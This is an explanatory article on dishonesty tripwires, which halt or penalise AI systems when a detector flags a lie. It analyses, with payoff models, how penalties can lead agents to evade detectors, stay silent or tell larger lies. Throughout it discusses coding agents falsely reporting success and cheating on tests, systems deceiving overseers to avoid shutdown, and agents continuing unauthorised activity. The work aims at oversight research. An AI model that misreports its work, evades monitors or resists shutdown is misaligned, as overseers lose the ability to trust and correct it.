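# Shutting down or penalising AI systems for detected lies, and the incentives this creates

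## What a dishonesty tripwire is and how it can change behaviour

A dishonesty tripwire is a mechanism that automatically stops or penalises an artificial intelligence (AI) system when a detector flags one of its statements as a lie. It is meant to make AI systems more truthful, or at least to limit the damage they can do by lying. But a system can avoid triggering the tripwire either by telling the truth or by lying in ways the detector misses, and the central question about any such design is which of these it leads to.

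Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, to repair a login page. The agent changes the code and runs the project's twelve tests. Two fail, but the agent ends the job by reporting "all tests pass". A separate program, the detector, reads the report alongside a log of the agent's actions and scores it 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a more probable lie. The operator has set the tripwire to halt the session at any score above 0.8, so the session stops before anyone uses the code.

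The example is invented, but reports like it are common. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user's challenge, and 69.3% of those overstated success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which had announced completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. One plausible reason agents overstate success is that they are rewarded for claiming it. Yang and colleagues point out that an evaluator who credits a stated accomplishment without checking the records rewards the report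 rather than the work.

### Lies, honest errors and detector scores

Many of these false reports are not lies. A system lies when it makes a statement that its own information contradicts, in order to make someone believe it. No definition of lying is universally accepted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*. The definition that an earlier version of the entry lists as most common requires speakers to believe their assertion is false and to intend to deceive the hearer about it. AI researchers often require less, because there is no settled way to establish what a language model intends. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count any false statement that the model believes to be false. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, define deception by its effects, calling a signal deceptive if it gives the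 receiver a belief at odds with the sender's own and the receiver then acts in a way that benefits the sender.

For the coding agent, "its own information" means the test output it has read and whatever it wrote in its reasoning. If the output was garbled and the agent took a failure for a pass, its report is false but the error is honest. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real sessions, treats a false claim as a mistake only if there was something the agent could have misinterpreted, such as an exit code or a partial log. A test result with no source anywhere in the record is a fabrication. The study found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of sessions, far below the 37% that Yang and colleagues report. Neither figure is a rate of lying, and most of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. Overselling was "severe" only if it had serious consequences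 or was flagrant, whereas Yang and colleagues could count any assertion that went beyond the evidence as unfaithful.

Some false statements also fall between lies and errors. Cooney and colleagues imagine a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model may have come to believe this, or it may say it as a conditioned reflex, with no internal sense of asserting a falsehood. An agent that ends every job with "all tests pass" because such endings were frequent in its training would be in the same position.

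Telling these cases apart is hard even for the people who set up the experiment. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions neutrally and then under pressure, and treated contradictions as candidate lies. When a second model reviewed the candidates with full information, about a quarter of the labels changed. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that a label based only on a small coding agent's actions marked nine runs as false claims of completion. In all nine, the agent had altered a contradictory test and said so in its report.

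A lie detector is any method that scores how likely a system's statement is to be a lie. Some detectors use text. A chain-of-thought monitor is a second model that checks the first model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and the detector that Yang and colleagues built compares each claim in a work report with the record of what the agent did. An activation probe is a simple classifier that scores the model's internal activity instead. For any of these methods, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the tripwire acts.

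Two rates describe how a detector performs at a given threshold. Suppose the coding agent writes 1,000 reports, of which 50 are lies. If the detector flags 40 of the lies, its true positive rate (TPR), the share of lies that it flags, is 80%. If it also flags 19 of the 950 honest reports, its false positive rate (FPR), the share of honest statements that it flags, is 2%. The tripwire has activated 59 times. Each activation is a trip, and the 19 caused by honest reports are false trips. A trip on an honest error also counts as a false trip, even though the developer may be glad of it. Lowering the threshold catches more lies but also causes more false trips, and raising it does the reverse.

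### What a trip sets off

Halting the session is only one possible consequence of a trip. During training, a trip can lower the model's reward for its answer. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a scheme in which low-cost reviewers judge most of the answers and prefer a deceptive one when they do not notice the deception. The detector sends suspicious answers to a more careful and more expensive reviewer, who marks the lies down. A trip can also call a human. At OpenAI, staff must pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) presents this rule as a step towards fully autonomous shutdown. The operator can instead hand the login repair to a weaker model that it trusts more, so the developer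 still gets help, though of lower quality. A company can also count trips in tests before launch and block the release of a model that sets off too many.

Halting the session protects the developer from one false report, but it doesn't change the model, which could write the same report again. Lowering the reward does change the model that will write later reports, though it doesn't protect anyone from the current one.

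### Bostrom's tripwires

The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes a tripwire as a mechanism that runs diagnostic tests on an AI system, possibly without its knowledge, and shuts it down if there are signs of dangerous activity. Programmers can then study the recordings, change the system and restart it, or abandon the project. Bostrom distinguished tripwires that monitor behaviour (such as attempts to break out of confinement), ability (such as unexpectedly fast improvement) and content (the system's internal processes). The lie-detecting tripwire derives directly from the most ambitious version of content monitoring, which would scan the system's thinking for the moment it first forms the intention to conceal its aims.

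Bostrom recommended tripwires as an extra precaution during development and doubted that they could do much more. A superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability, might subvert any tripwire people devised. Content monitoring also works only if the system's intentions are legible. He noted that some neural networks store information in ways that need not match human concepts, and thought this might be a reason to avoid building such systems. Developers built them anyway, and the activation probe is an attempt to read them. Bostrom also warned that if impatient managers restart the system after a token change that merely stops the tripwire from triggering on the next run, "no safety has been gained". Katja Grace, introducing the chapter to a reading group in *Superintelligence 13*, added that tripwires seem only to stall a dangerous system without providing a way to use it safely.

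The word has since acquired a separate meaning in AI policy. In Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), for example, a tripwire is a level of capability that obliges a company to adopt stronger safeguards.

### Training and anticipation

A tripwire can change how a system behaves later through training or through anticipation. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that score higher reward. Suppose the coding agent writes eight reports on the same failed login repair. Two admit the failures and six claim that all tests pass. The detector flags four of the six false reports, which lowers their reward. The algorithm compares all eight and makes the four flagged reports less likely and the other four more likely, but those other four include the two lies that the detector missed. Over thousands of jobs, the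 agent drifts towards either honest reports or undetected lies, depending on which occur more often and receive more reward. This can happen without the agent having any foresight or knowing that a detector exists.

Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that, under such a scheme, the best-scoring policy is still to lie when the detector misses the lie and the low-cost reviewer prefers it to the truth. Even so, training produced honest models in some of their experiments. OpenAI takes the danger seriously and has designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

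Trip results can also shape a model when they don't automatically affect its reward, as in Bostrom's example of impatient managers. A team that adjusts its coding agent after every trip and keeps the version that trips least is selecting by hand for agents that don't set off the detector, some of which will be honest.

A system that knows of the tripwire, from its instructions or from published descriptions in its training text, can also take the consequences into account before it writes anything. Bostrom distinguished tripwires from what he called incentive methods because a tripwire works whether or not the system knows what will follow. Once the system does know, the tripwire also acts as an incentive method. It still stops the session, but it also gives the system a reason to avoid being stopped, if the system cares about that.

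The best evidence in these sources that an announcement alone can change behaviour comes from Ghosh, who gave the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 a set of 60 programming tasks whose visible tests no correct program can pass, so every pass is a cheat. The model cheated 22 times. When one sentence was added to its instructions, saying that an AI reviewer would read the whole transcript to check for cheating, it cheated 8 times. Nobody retrained the model between the two conditions, so training on the reviewer's findings cannot explain the change. It is much less clear whether the notice worked as a deterrent. A plain instruction not to tailor the code to the tests, which didn't mention a reviewer, cut the cheating to 1, so the notice may have worked largely by telling the model what the user wanted. The notice also threatened no penalty, and the experiment counted cheating in code, not lies in reports.

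An AI system that anticipates a tripwire acts on what it believes about the tripwire, so a false belief can lead to bad behaviour. During evaluations in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI read public descriptions of how a test graded its answers and concluded that the correct answer they already had would not be enough. They continued unauthorised activity for days to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the grader did not contain. A tripwire could have a similar effect. A coding agent that wrongly believes the detector punishes any mention of failing tests has a reason not to mention them.

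A tripwire can therefore still change behaviour even if the operator keeps trips out of training. The operator of the login agent could halt sessions on a trip, seal the records, and never use them to adjust any model. But the agent may still have read the operator's policy, and if it is trying to finish the job, it has the same reason as before to avoid a halt, whether by reporting truthfully or in some other way. To remove this incentive, the operator would have to keep the tripwire secret, which is difficult when companies describe the practice in public. A secret tripwire that has no influence on training or the choice of models stops what it catches but gives the system no new incentive.

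### What the agent may do instead

The login agent can respond to a tripwire in several ways. It may become honest and report that two tests fail. It may keep lying and be caught, in which case the tripwire limits the harm without improving the agent. It may turn to evasion, lying in a way the detector misses. Or it may resort to silence, reporting that the login page is finished without mentioning the tests, or to refusal, declining to give a report at all.

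Silence is easy to overlook, because a lie detector scores only assertions, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false, as Hopkins and colleagues observe. Models can stay silent about cheating even without a tripwire. When Ghosh asked for a final report, all 55 cheating runs disclosed the cheat. When no report was requested, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the larger Opus 5.5 mentioned it in none of their 52 cheating runs, mostly because they wrote no visible text at all. A lie detector would have had nothing to score in most of those runs, but a standing request for a report would have revealed the cheating.

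Honesty, evasion and silence all reduce the number of trips, so an operator who watches only that number cannot tell which of them caused a fall. For the login page, the operator can easily check by running the twelve tests again and comparing the result with what the agent wrote. But there is no comparable test for many of the statements people would most like to check, such as those about what a model knows or is trying to do.

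## When punishing detected lies makes hiding them pay

Economists have studied a human version of this problem since the 1960s. A tax authority that fines the evasion it finds gives people a reason to pay their taxes, but it also gives those who still cheat a reason to cheat more carefully. The economic theory of law enforcement describes when each incentive is stronger, and it applies to a lie detector with few changes if the AI system responds to penalties at all.

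*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine deters as well as a certain fine of $100. Police and courts are expensive, whereas a fine only transfers money, so the cheapest policy towards such people is to catch very few offenders and punish them very heavily. Becker noted that English-speaking countries tended towards this policy in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when sentences were severe and offenders were unlikely to be caught. A developer with a mediocre lie detector might likewise penalise the system more heavily each time the detector goes off.

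The remedy assumes that offenders cannot change their chance of capture. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, let offenders spend resources to lower that chance, and found that the best fine was then not necessarily the highest possible one. This is because a higher fine can strengthen the incentive to hide, according to the summary in *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, developed this into the general principle that a penalty discourages the offence but also encourages those who still commit it to try harder to escape detection. For example, a longer sentence for securities fraud deters some fraud but makes the remaining fraudsters more careful.

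Economists disagree about how much this should change the law. Tabbach (2010), in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, found that Malik's argument against maximal penalties holds if the only punishment is a fine but fails if it is imprisonment. These economists ask what is best for society as a whole, and they count offenders' effort to hide as one of several losses. The operator of a tripwire has the narrower concern of whether the system tells the truth, so it is enough to compare the system's own payoffs.

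### The payoffs of honesty, plain lying and evasion

Take the coding agent again, with two of its twelve tests failing. Suppose that the false report "all tests pass" gains it g more than an honest report would, perhaps as a higher rating, and that a trip costs it L. The detector flags a share p of plain lies (its TPR) and a share f of honest reports (its FPR). The agent can also lie evasively. That costs an extra c, for instance in additional work or in a weaker claim that convinces fewer people, and it lowers the share of lies that the detector flags to q. The expected payoffs are:

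- honesty: −fL
- a plain lie: g − pL
- evasion: g − c − qL

Honesty is better for the AI system than a plain lie if (p − f)L is greater than g. It is better than evasion only if (q − f)L is greater than g − c. The second condition doesn't contain p, the detector's success rate on plain lies, so the operator can't use that rate to judge whether honesty is better for the system than evasion.

Suppose a lie gains the agent 1, evading detection reduces that gain by 0.5, and the detector flags 80% of plain lies, 10% of evasive ones and, for now, no honest reports. If the agent couldn't evade, any penalty above 1.25 would make honesty its best choice. If it can, plain lying is best for penalties up to about 0.71, evasion is best from there to 5, and honesty is best only above 5. An operator who set the penalty at 1.5, based on the detector's 80% success rate, would get an agent that lies as often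 as before but now hides its lies.

The operator might also think the penalty had worked. As the penalty rises past 0.71, the share of lies that set off the tripwire drops from 80% to 10%, so trips fall by seven eighths while the number of lies stays the same.

### The effect of false trips

Now suppose the detector also flags 5% of honest reports. A larger penalty then makes honesty less attractive too, and the penalty at which honesty becomes the best choice rises from 5 to 10. If the detector flags 10% of honest reports, honesty is never the best choice, however large the penalty.

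| Penalty L | Plain lie | Evasion | Honesty, f = 0 | Honesty, f = 0.05 | Honesty, f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 4 | −2.20 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| 8 | −5.40 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| 12 | −8.60 | −0.70 | 0 | −0.60 | −1.20 |

In the last column f equals q, so the detector flags evasive lies and honest reports equally often. A larger penalty then lowers both payoffs by the same amount, and evasion keeps its advantage of 0.5. More generally, if evasion is profitable before any penalty (g is greater than c) and q is no higher than f, no penalty is large enough to deter it. If there are no false trips and the detector flags at least a few evasive lies, some penalty will always deter evasion, although it may have to be enormous.

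The same reasoning applies to legal penalties. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) consider police who stop drivers at random and give them a blood-alcohol test that sometimes errs. Clearing drunk drivers weakens deterrence, but so does convicting sober ones, because staying sober then does less to reduce a driver's expected fine. In their formula, as in the payoff model, deterrence depends on the penalty multiplied by the difference between two rates, here the rates at which drunk and sober drivers are convicted.

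When q is below f, a harsher penalty can turn an honest agent into an evasive one. Suppose that evasion reduces the agent's payoff by 1.2, which is 0.2 more than the lie adds, and that the detector flags 5% of evasive lies, 10% of honest reports and, as before, 80% of plain lies. Plain lying is best for the agent at penalties up to about 1.43, and honesty is best from there to 4. Above 4, evasive lying is best, because the lower chance of being flagged is worth more than the 0.2 the agent loses. An operator who raised the penalty from 3 to 6 as a precaution would therefore move the agent from honesty to evasive lying.

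False positives also give an honest agent a reason to say less. With a penalty of 8 and a false positive rate of 5%, the agent loses an average of 0.4 for each honest report, so it does better to stay silent if silence brings a smaller loss. Polinsky and Shavell describe similar effects in people. Mistaken convictions drive some people out of an activity altogether, and those who stay often take excessive care to avoid being wrongly found at fault. An agent that writes reports might similarly hedge every sentence until the developer learns little from them.

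One possible response to evasion is to act on weaker evidence. *Avoidance, Errors and the Optimal Standard of Proof* finds that when offenders can reduce their chance of detection, the best standard of proof is weaker than "preponderance of the evidence", the rule that a claim must be more likely true than not. For a tripwire, this corresponds to a lower threshold. A lower threshold also raises f, so it strengthens the incentive to be honest only if q rises by more than f does. If lowering the threshold lifts q from 0.1 to 0.25 and f from 0 to 0.05, honesty becomes the best choice at a penalty of 2.5 instead of 5. If both rates rise by 0.1, the required penalty stays at 5 and the honest agent now suffers false trips. In the worst case, evasive lies and honest reports have the same distribution of detector scores, so q equals f at every threshold and changing the threshold cannot help.

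### Making evasion less productive

Improving the detector on plain lies helps little. If p rises from 0.8 to 0.95 in the original example, the agent switches to evasion at a penalty of about 0.59 instead of 0.71, and honesty still requires a penalty above 5. Improving the detector on evasive lies has a much larger effect. With p still at 0.8, raising q from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the required penalty to about 1.67. At a q of 0.4, evasion is never the best choice, and the required penalty is 1.25, the same as if the agent could not evade at all. The detector doesn't have to be as good on evasive lies as on plain ones, because evasion already uses up half of what the agent gains from the lie.

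Sanchirico argues that lawmakers, who tend to want to punish evasion separately, are largely mistaken, and an operator might share their instinct. People can conceal evasion just as they conceal other offences, so punishing it encourages them to hide it. The rapper Lil' Kim, for example, on trial for lying to a grand jury, lied to the trial jury about having lied. Threats alone could discourage each further layer of concealment only if the penalty rose from one layer to the next, and no court can reliably tell the layers apart. In the payoff model, an additional penalty for evasive lies has a simpler weakness, which is that it applies only when the detector catches one. At a q of 0.1, the agent therefore discounts it by 90%.

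Sanchirico recommends procedures that make effort spent on concealment less effective. Interrogators can keep notes while denying them to the person they are questioning, which makes a detailed false story harder to sustain. Prosecutors can offer leniency to employees who secretly kept copies of incriminating documents, so that shredding the originals achieves less. He warns that making concealment more laborious is not enough, since offenders may respond by trying harder.

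A log of test runs that the coding agent cannot alter has this effect, because a false claim about the tests will contradict the log however the agent words it. But the log doesn't help with claims about things it doesn't record. Raskolnikov argues in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation* that when the law sets the same penalty for many kinds of tax evasion, rational taxpayers pick the kind that is hardest for the government to detect. A tripwire with one penalty for all lies creates a similar incentive to switch to lies that nobody can check.

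### What a shutdown takes away

During training, a developer can make the penalty for a flagged lie as large as the training method allows, but a shutdown takes away only what the agent could still have achieved. Economists have described similar limits on human punishments. Becker measured a prison sentence by the earnings and freedom the prisoner gives up, so the same sentence is a lighter punishment for someone who could earn little outside. Polinsky and Shavell assume that no fine can exceed what the offender owns.

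Suppose the login repair belongs to a ten-part job, and the agent values each part at 1 and reports after finishing each one. A lie in the first report puts the other nine parts at risk. With the original numbers and no false trips, honesty is best while more than five parts remain, and evasion is best when one to four remain. At the final report, a plain lie is best because there are no remaining parts to lose. If the detector also flags 5% of honest reports, honesty is best only when more than ten parts remain, which never happens in this job.

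Developers most need to trust the agent's claim that the whole job is done and works, but the agent makes that claim at the end, when the threat of a shutdown is weakest. A shutdown may still protect the developer at that point by stopping anyone from using the code, but it gives the agent little reason to tell the truth.

Employers have a similar problem with staff who can lose only their jobs. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the threat of dismissal or a pay cut may not deter employees from rigging bids, and they see this as a reason for the state to threaten prison. An operator who wanted a stronger threat than halting the session would need a consequence that extended beyond it, and that would work only on a system that cared about its later use, its values or its continued existence. Whether AI systems care about these things is a separate question.

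### One penalty for every lie

A shutdown is also the same penalty for every lie that crosses the threshold. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, illustrated the problem with uniform penalties with a thief who loses a hand for taking five dollars and "had just as well take $5,000". Punishing the small theft so heavily leaves no harsher penalty to discourage the large one. Stigler called the additional penalty that an offender expects for doing something worse marginal deterrence.

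The coding agent can choose between two lies. It can claim that all tests pass, which gains it 1, or it can add that it completed a security review that never took place, which brings the gain to 3. If both lies carry the same penalty and the same risk of detection, the larger lie is better for the agent by 2, whatever the penalty. A higher penalty may stop the agent from lying, but if the agent still lies, it has no reason to keep the lie small.

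A graded penalty could restore the difference. For plain lies, the penalty for the larger claim would have to be at least 2.5 higher than for the smaller one, since the agent expects to be penalised 80% of the time. For evasive lies, the gap would have to be 20. Evasion therefore weakens the effect of differences between penalties as well as the effect of their overall level. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) apply their model to price-fixing cartels and find that tougher punishment may lead to more severe crime, because offenders spend more on avoiding detection, which lowers the chance of detection and makes a worse offence worth the risk.

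Grading penalties may encourage small lies, because the operator has to keep the penalty for them low to leave room for heavier ones. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that looking harder for worse offences can also create marginal deterrence, as when police devote more resources to kidnappers who kill their victims than to those who don't. An operator could similarly check every claim about security but only a sample of the claims about formatting. The operator can also scale the response when a detector trips, from a closer review of a minor claim, to handing the work to a trusted model, to a full stop for a dangerous claim.

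Like uniform penalties, the risk of being caught over repeated lies pushes the agent towards larger lies. Stigler observed that the chance of at least one conviction rises quickly with the number of offences, which favours rare, large crimes over frequent small ones. If the detector flags each evasive lie independently with a probability of 10%, an agent that tells ten has a 65% chance of being flagged at least once. If a single large lie would get the agent what it wants, the risk is only 10%. And if the agent has already told a lie that it expects the detector to catch, a second lie before the shutdown brings no further penalty.

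### Lower penalties for admitting a lie

Many legal systems treat offenders more leniently if they report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analysed when this makes sense. In their basic model, an offender who stays silent faces a penalty with some probability, and one who comes forward pays a smaller amount for certain. Offenders report themselves if the certain amount is no more than the expected penalty for silence. Polinsky and Shavell give an example with a $1,000 fine and a 10% chance of detection. The expected fine is $100, so reducing the fine to $99 for those who confess will lead offenders to report themselves while hardly changing how many people offend.

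The scheme is appealing because it saves on investigation without weakening deterrence, but by design it doesn't strengthen deterrence either, which is a serious limitation for a dishonesty tripwire. Under the original numbers with a penalty of 4 and no false trips, an agent that has lied and gained 1 can still conceal the lie. Concealment uses up 0.5 and carries a 10% risk of losing 4, for a total expected loss of 0.9. The agent will therefore admit the lie only if the penalty for admitting it is less than 0.9. But then lying and admitting it leaves the agent with a gain of more than 0.1, whereas honesty from the start leaves it with nothing.

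To make honesty the best choice, the penalty for admitting a lie would have to exceed what the lie gains. To attract admissions, it would also have to be smaller than the expected loss from concealing the lie. With these numbers, both conditions can be met only if the penalty for undisclosed lies is above 5. If that penalty is 8, for example, any penalty for admitted lies between 1 and 1.3 meets both. If the detector also flags some honest reports, the two conditions combine into (q − f)L > g − c, the same inequality as before. Self-reporting therefore cannot make honesty the best choice when the tripwire's penalty is too weak to do so alone.

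An admission can still be worth having because it lets the developer find out about two failing tests before anyone relies on the login page. Similarly, in Polinsky and Shavell's example, an early report of a toxic leak lets people contain it. An agent that lies and then corrects itself is safer than one that lies and hides it.

If admitting a lie cancels the reward for the false report, the agent loses at least the 1 it gained by lying. That is already more than the 0.9 it would give up to conceal the lie, and at a penalty of 4 the agent will say nothing. The operator can avoid this by letting the agent keep part of the gain or by rewarding the admission separately, an approach that resembles OpenAI's experiments with confessions.

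A low penalty for admitting a lie has a drawback when some agents are better at hiding than others. An agent that cannot conceal its lies would be honest at a penalty of 4, because it would lose an average of 2.2 more than it gained from a lie it didn't admit. If that agent could admit the lie for a penalty of only 0.9, it would profit from lying first and admitting afterwards. Sanchirico raises the same objection to a proposal by the economist Robert Innes, who suggested setting the reduced penalty just low enough to make hiding pointless. A reduction large enough to stop skilled evaders from hiding is too generous for everyone else, and the authorities usually can't tell the two groups apart.

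If reporting a small violation slows or ends an investigation, offenders can also confess to something minor to hide something serious. Sanchirico offers this as one explanation for why the violations that companies disclosed under a US Environmental Protection Agency self-reporting programme were disproportionately minor. Kaplow and Shavell's theory contains a partial remedy. When offences vary in seriousness, the best scheme in their theory is to examine people less often if they admit a lesser offence than if they report nothing, and to leave alone only those who admit the most serious offences. An operator following that rule would keep checking the coding agent's work after it had confessed to a trivial fault.

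The penalty for admitting a lie can be too low as well as too high. With a penalty of 4 for detected lies and a false positive rate of 10%, an honest agent expects to lose 0.4 through false trips. If the penalty for admitting is less than that and an admission protects the agent from the detector, it gains by confessing to a lie it never told. Kaplow and Shavell note that if a scheme induces all the guilty to confess, everyone the authorities later punish for a false report is innocent. By the same reasoning, if leniency led every agent that lied to confess, the tripwire's remaining trips would all be false.

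### What the payoff model assumes

The payoff model describes a system that compares expected payoffs, which an AI system may not do. Becker said his theory did not require perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation", only that people respond to costs and benefits. Reinforcement learning can make an AI system respond to costs and benefits without deliberating, but it can reinforce only behaviour that the system tries. If the system never produces an evasive lie during training, the algorithm cannot reward one, and the system may become honest even where the payoffs favour evasion. Training experiments could test whether this happens.

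The model also treats p, q and c as fixed numbers. In Sanchirico's account, the probability of detection instead depends on how much effort offenders put into evasion, and they put in more as the penalty rises. Suppose the agent has a second form of evasion that takes more effort (c = 0.7) but lowers the detector's success rate to 2%. The agent does better with the first form when the penalty is below 2.5 and with the second when it is higher. If the detector has no false positives, adding the second form raises the penalty needed for honesty from 5 to 15. With a false positive rate of 2%, no penalty is sufficient. A value of q measured under a light penalty may therefore overstate how well the detector would work under a heavy one.

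The penalty can also affect the detection rate by changing what the operator does. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* criticises the usual assumption that the authorities can set the fine and the probability of detection independently, and shows that deterrence may fall as the expected punishment becomes more severe. A tripwire could have a similar problem. If every trip halts an important service, the operator has a reason to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, and the detector then misses more lies.

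## Whether a system has reason to avoid being shut down

The payoff model assumes that setting off the tripwire is always a loss to the AI system. This is true by design when the penalty is a lower reward in training. But shutdown is a loss only if the system would rather keep running. If the system is indifferent to shutdown or prefers it, the same tripwire would have a very different effect on whether it lies.

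### Why a system might resist shutdown

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) starts from a line by the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." If a machine's only goal is to fetch coffee, it fails when someone switches it off on the way, so staying on is a step towards the goal, just as finding the door is. This argument doesn't require the machine to fear death. It also applies to a machine whose goal is to cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi, and to a coding agent that hasn't finished its job.

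*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) made the argument more precise with theorems about agents that meet a few innocuous-looking conditions. Such agents will often try to prevent someone from pressing their shutdown button if they expect a better outcome from continuing, or try to get it pressed if they expect a better outcome from stopping, even when they have to give something up to do so.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that some current models resist shutdown in experiments but doubts that the theory supports a general fear of uncontrollable AI. An agent's goals may include respect for what people want, and this can outweigh its reasons to stay on. Thornley's conditions rule this out by assuming that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the shutdown button, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that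 would rather eat something it has picked up on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent could similarly prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop.

This is a good objection to the claim that capable systems will defy a direct request to stop, but it is less reassuring about tripwires. A tripwire halts the agent automatically, after the agent has chosen what to write, so an agent that would obey a request to stop may still choose its words to avoid the halt.

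### The shutdown game

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes a simple game in which the threat of shutdown leads to deception. An AI system is equally likely to be aligned with human wishes or unaligned. The system has this information, but the human overseer doesn't. The system chooses whether to help, and the overseer sees this choice before deciding whether to shut the system down.

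An aligned system gains 1 by helping and loses 1 by not helping, and for an unaligned system these are reversed. Both kinds gain 10 if they stay on and lose 10 if the overseer shuts them down. The system's payoffs are therefore:

| System | Helps, stays on | Helps, shut down | Doesn't help, stays on | Doesn't help, shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 11 | −9 | 9 | −11 |
| Unaligned | 9 | −11 | 11 | −9 |

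The overseer gains 1 for shutting down an unaligned system or sparing an aligned one, and loses 1 for either mistake. If each system did what it preferred, the overseer could shut down those that didn't help and would be right every time. But an unaligned system facing this overseer gets −9 by doing what it prefers and 9 by helping, so it helps. Both kinds of system then behave identically, and the overseer shuts neither down. Its average payoff falls from 1 to 0, the same as it would average by tossing a coin.

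Because survival matters ten times as much to the system as its own preferred act, even a weak threat produces this imitation. If the overseer stopped unhelpful systems only with probability p, an unaligned system would get 11 − 20p on average by not helping and 9 by helping, so it would do better to help whenever p was above 10%. The help this secures has some value, but the game ends after one move, so it doesn't show what the unaligned system would do later, once the overseer trusted it.

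Now suppose the overseer also asks the system whether it is aligned, and a lie detector that catches 80% of lies halts any system it flags. The overseer shuts down systems known to be unaligned, so an unaligned system that tells the truth is certain to lose 10. If it lies, it has a 20% chance of staying on, and its expected loss is only 6. Lying is better for the system unless the detector catches every lie. Making shutdown more unpleasant doesn't help, because telling the truth also leads to shutdown.

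A tripwire can therefore deter a coding agent from falsely claiming that all tests pass, since admitting the failures would only lead to a worse rating, but it cannot deter lies about facts that would lead the operator to shut the system down. To deter those lies, the operator would have to either treat an honest admission more mildly than a detected lie or find a way to check the fact directly. Ward and colleagues prove that a system has no incentive to deceive an overseer about something the overseer can already observe.

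Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, object to penalties for deception altogether. In their view, a system whose goals differ from those its programmers intended still gains by misleading them, so a penalty gives it a reason to search for deceptions the penalty doesn't cover. Even if the search fails, they argue, it was a mistake to build a system that runs it. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster to stop it burning bread. They therefore looked for designs that remove the motive to deceive instead of opposing it. Their argument concerns very capable systems with fixed goals, though, and judging by the payoff model, a penalty can sometimes make honesty the best choice even for a system that would otherwise lie.

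### Indifference to shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first hint of betrayal. A system that wants to survive has to gain control of the explosives, or of the person, before it betrays anyone. If the system doesn't care whether the explosives go off, it can skip that step, and the person will probably still be able to stop it.

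It is difficult to choose the right value for a system to place on being shut down. Soares and colleagues show that if the value is too low, the system will try to prevent shutdown, and if it is too high, the system will try to cause it. The right value also changes over time. If a system starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery, it has more to lose by being shut down, so the original value is now too low.

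Utility indifference, the method that Armstrong proposed and Soares and colleagues adapted, keeps adjusting the value. If no shutdown occurs, the system receives its normal utility, U_N. If one does occur, it receives a utility for shutting down properly, U_S, plus a correction that depends on its earlier action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no shutdown, a] − E[U_S | shutdown, a]

When a system is shut down, the correction adds to its reward the amount it would have expected without the shutdown, minus the amount it expects from shutting down. If a coding agent expects a reward of 9 from the rest of its job and 0 from a halt, the correction is 9, so it expects 9 either way.

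The correction removes both the agent's motive to hide its lies and the deterrent against lying. Suppose, as before, that the false report "all tests pass" gains the agent 1 and that evading the detector loses it 0.5. An honest report is then worth 9 to the agent, an evasive lie 9.5 and a plain lie 10, however good the detector is. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that a system that doesn't resist shutdown won't deceive anyone to avoid it. It may still lie for other reasons, such as to get a better rating.

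For an indifferent system, the tripwire can only limit the harm from lies, but it may do this rather well. At the detection rates used earlier, it stops 80 of every 100 lies by an indifferent system, but only 10 of every 100 by a system that evades detection. An operator who cannot make the penalty large enough to produce honesty may therefore be better off with an indifferent system. This advantage would disappear if the developer also trained the system on the tripwire's detections, since training could teach it to avoid detection regardless of its original preferences.

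### Problems with utility indifference

An indifferent system has no reason to keep its own shutdown mechanism working. Soares and colleagues give the example of a system that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machinery obey shutdown commands is even slightly inconvenient, the system won't do it, because the correction offsets whatever goes wrong in a shutdown. Likewise, a coding agent that delegated work to other agents would have no reason to connect them to the tripwire.

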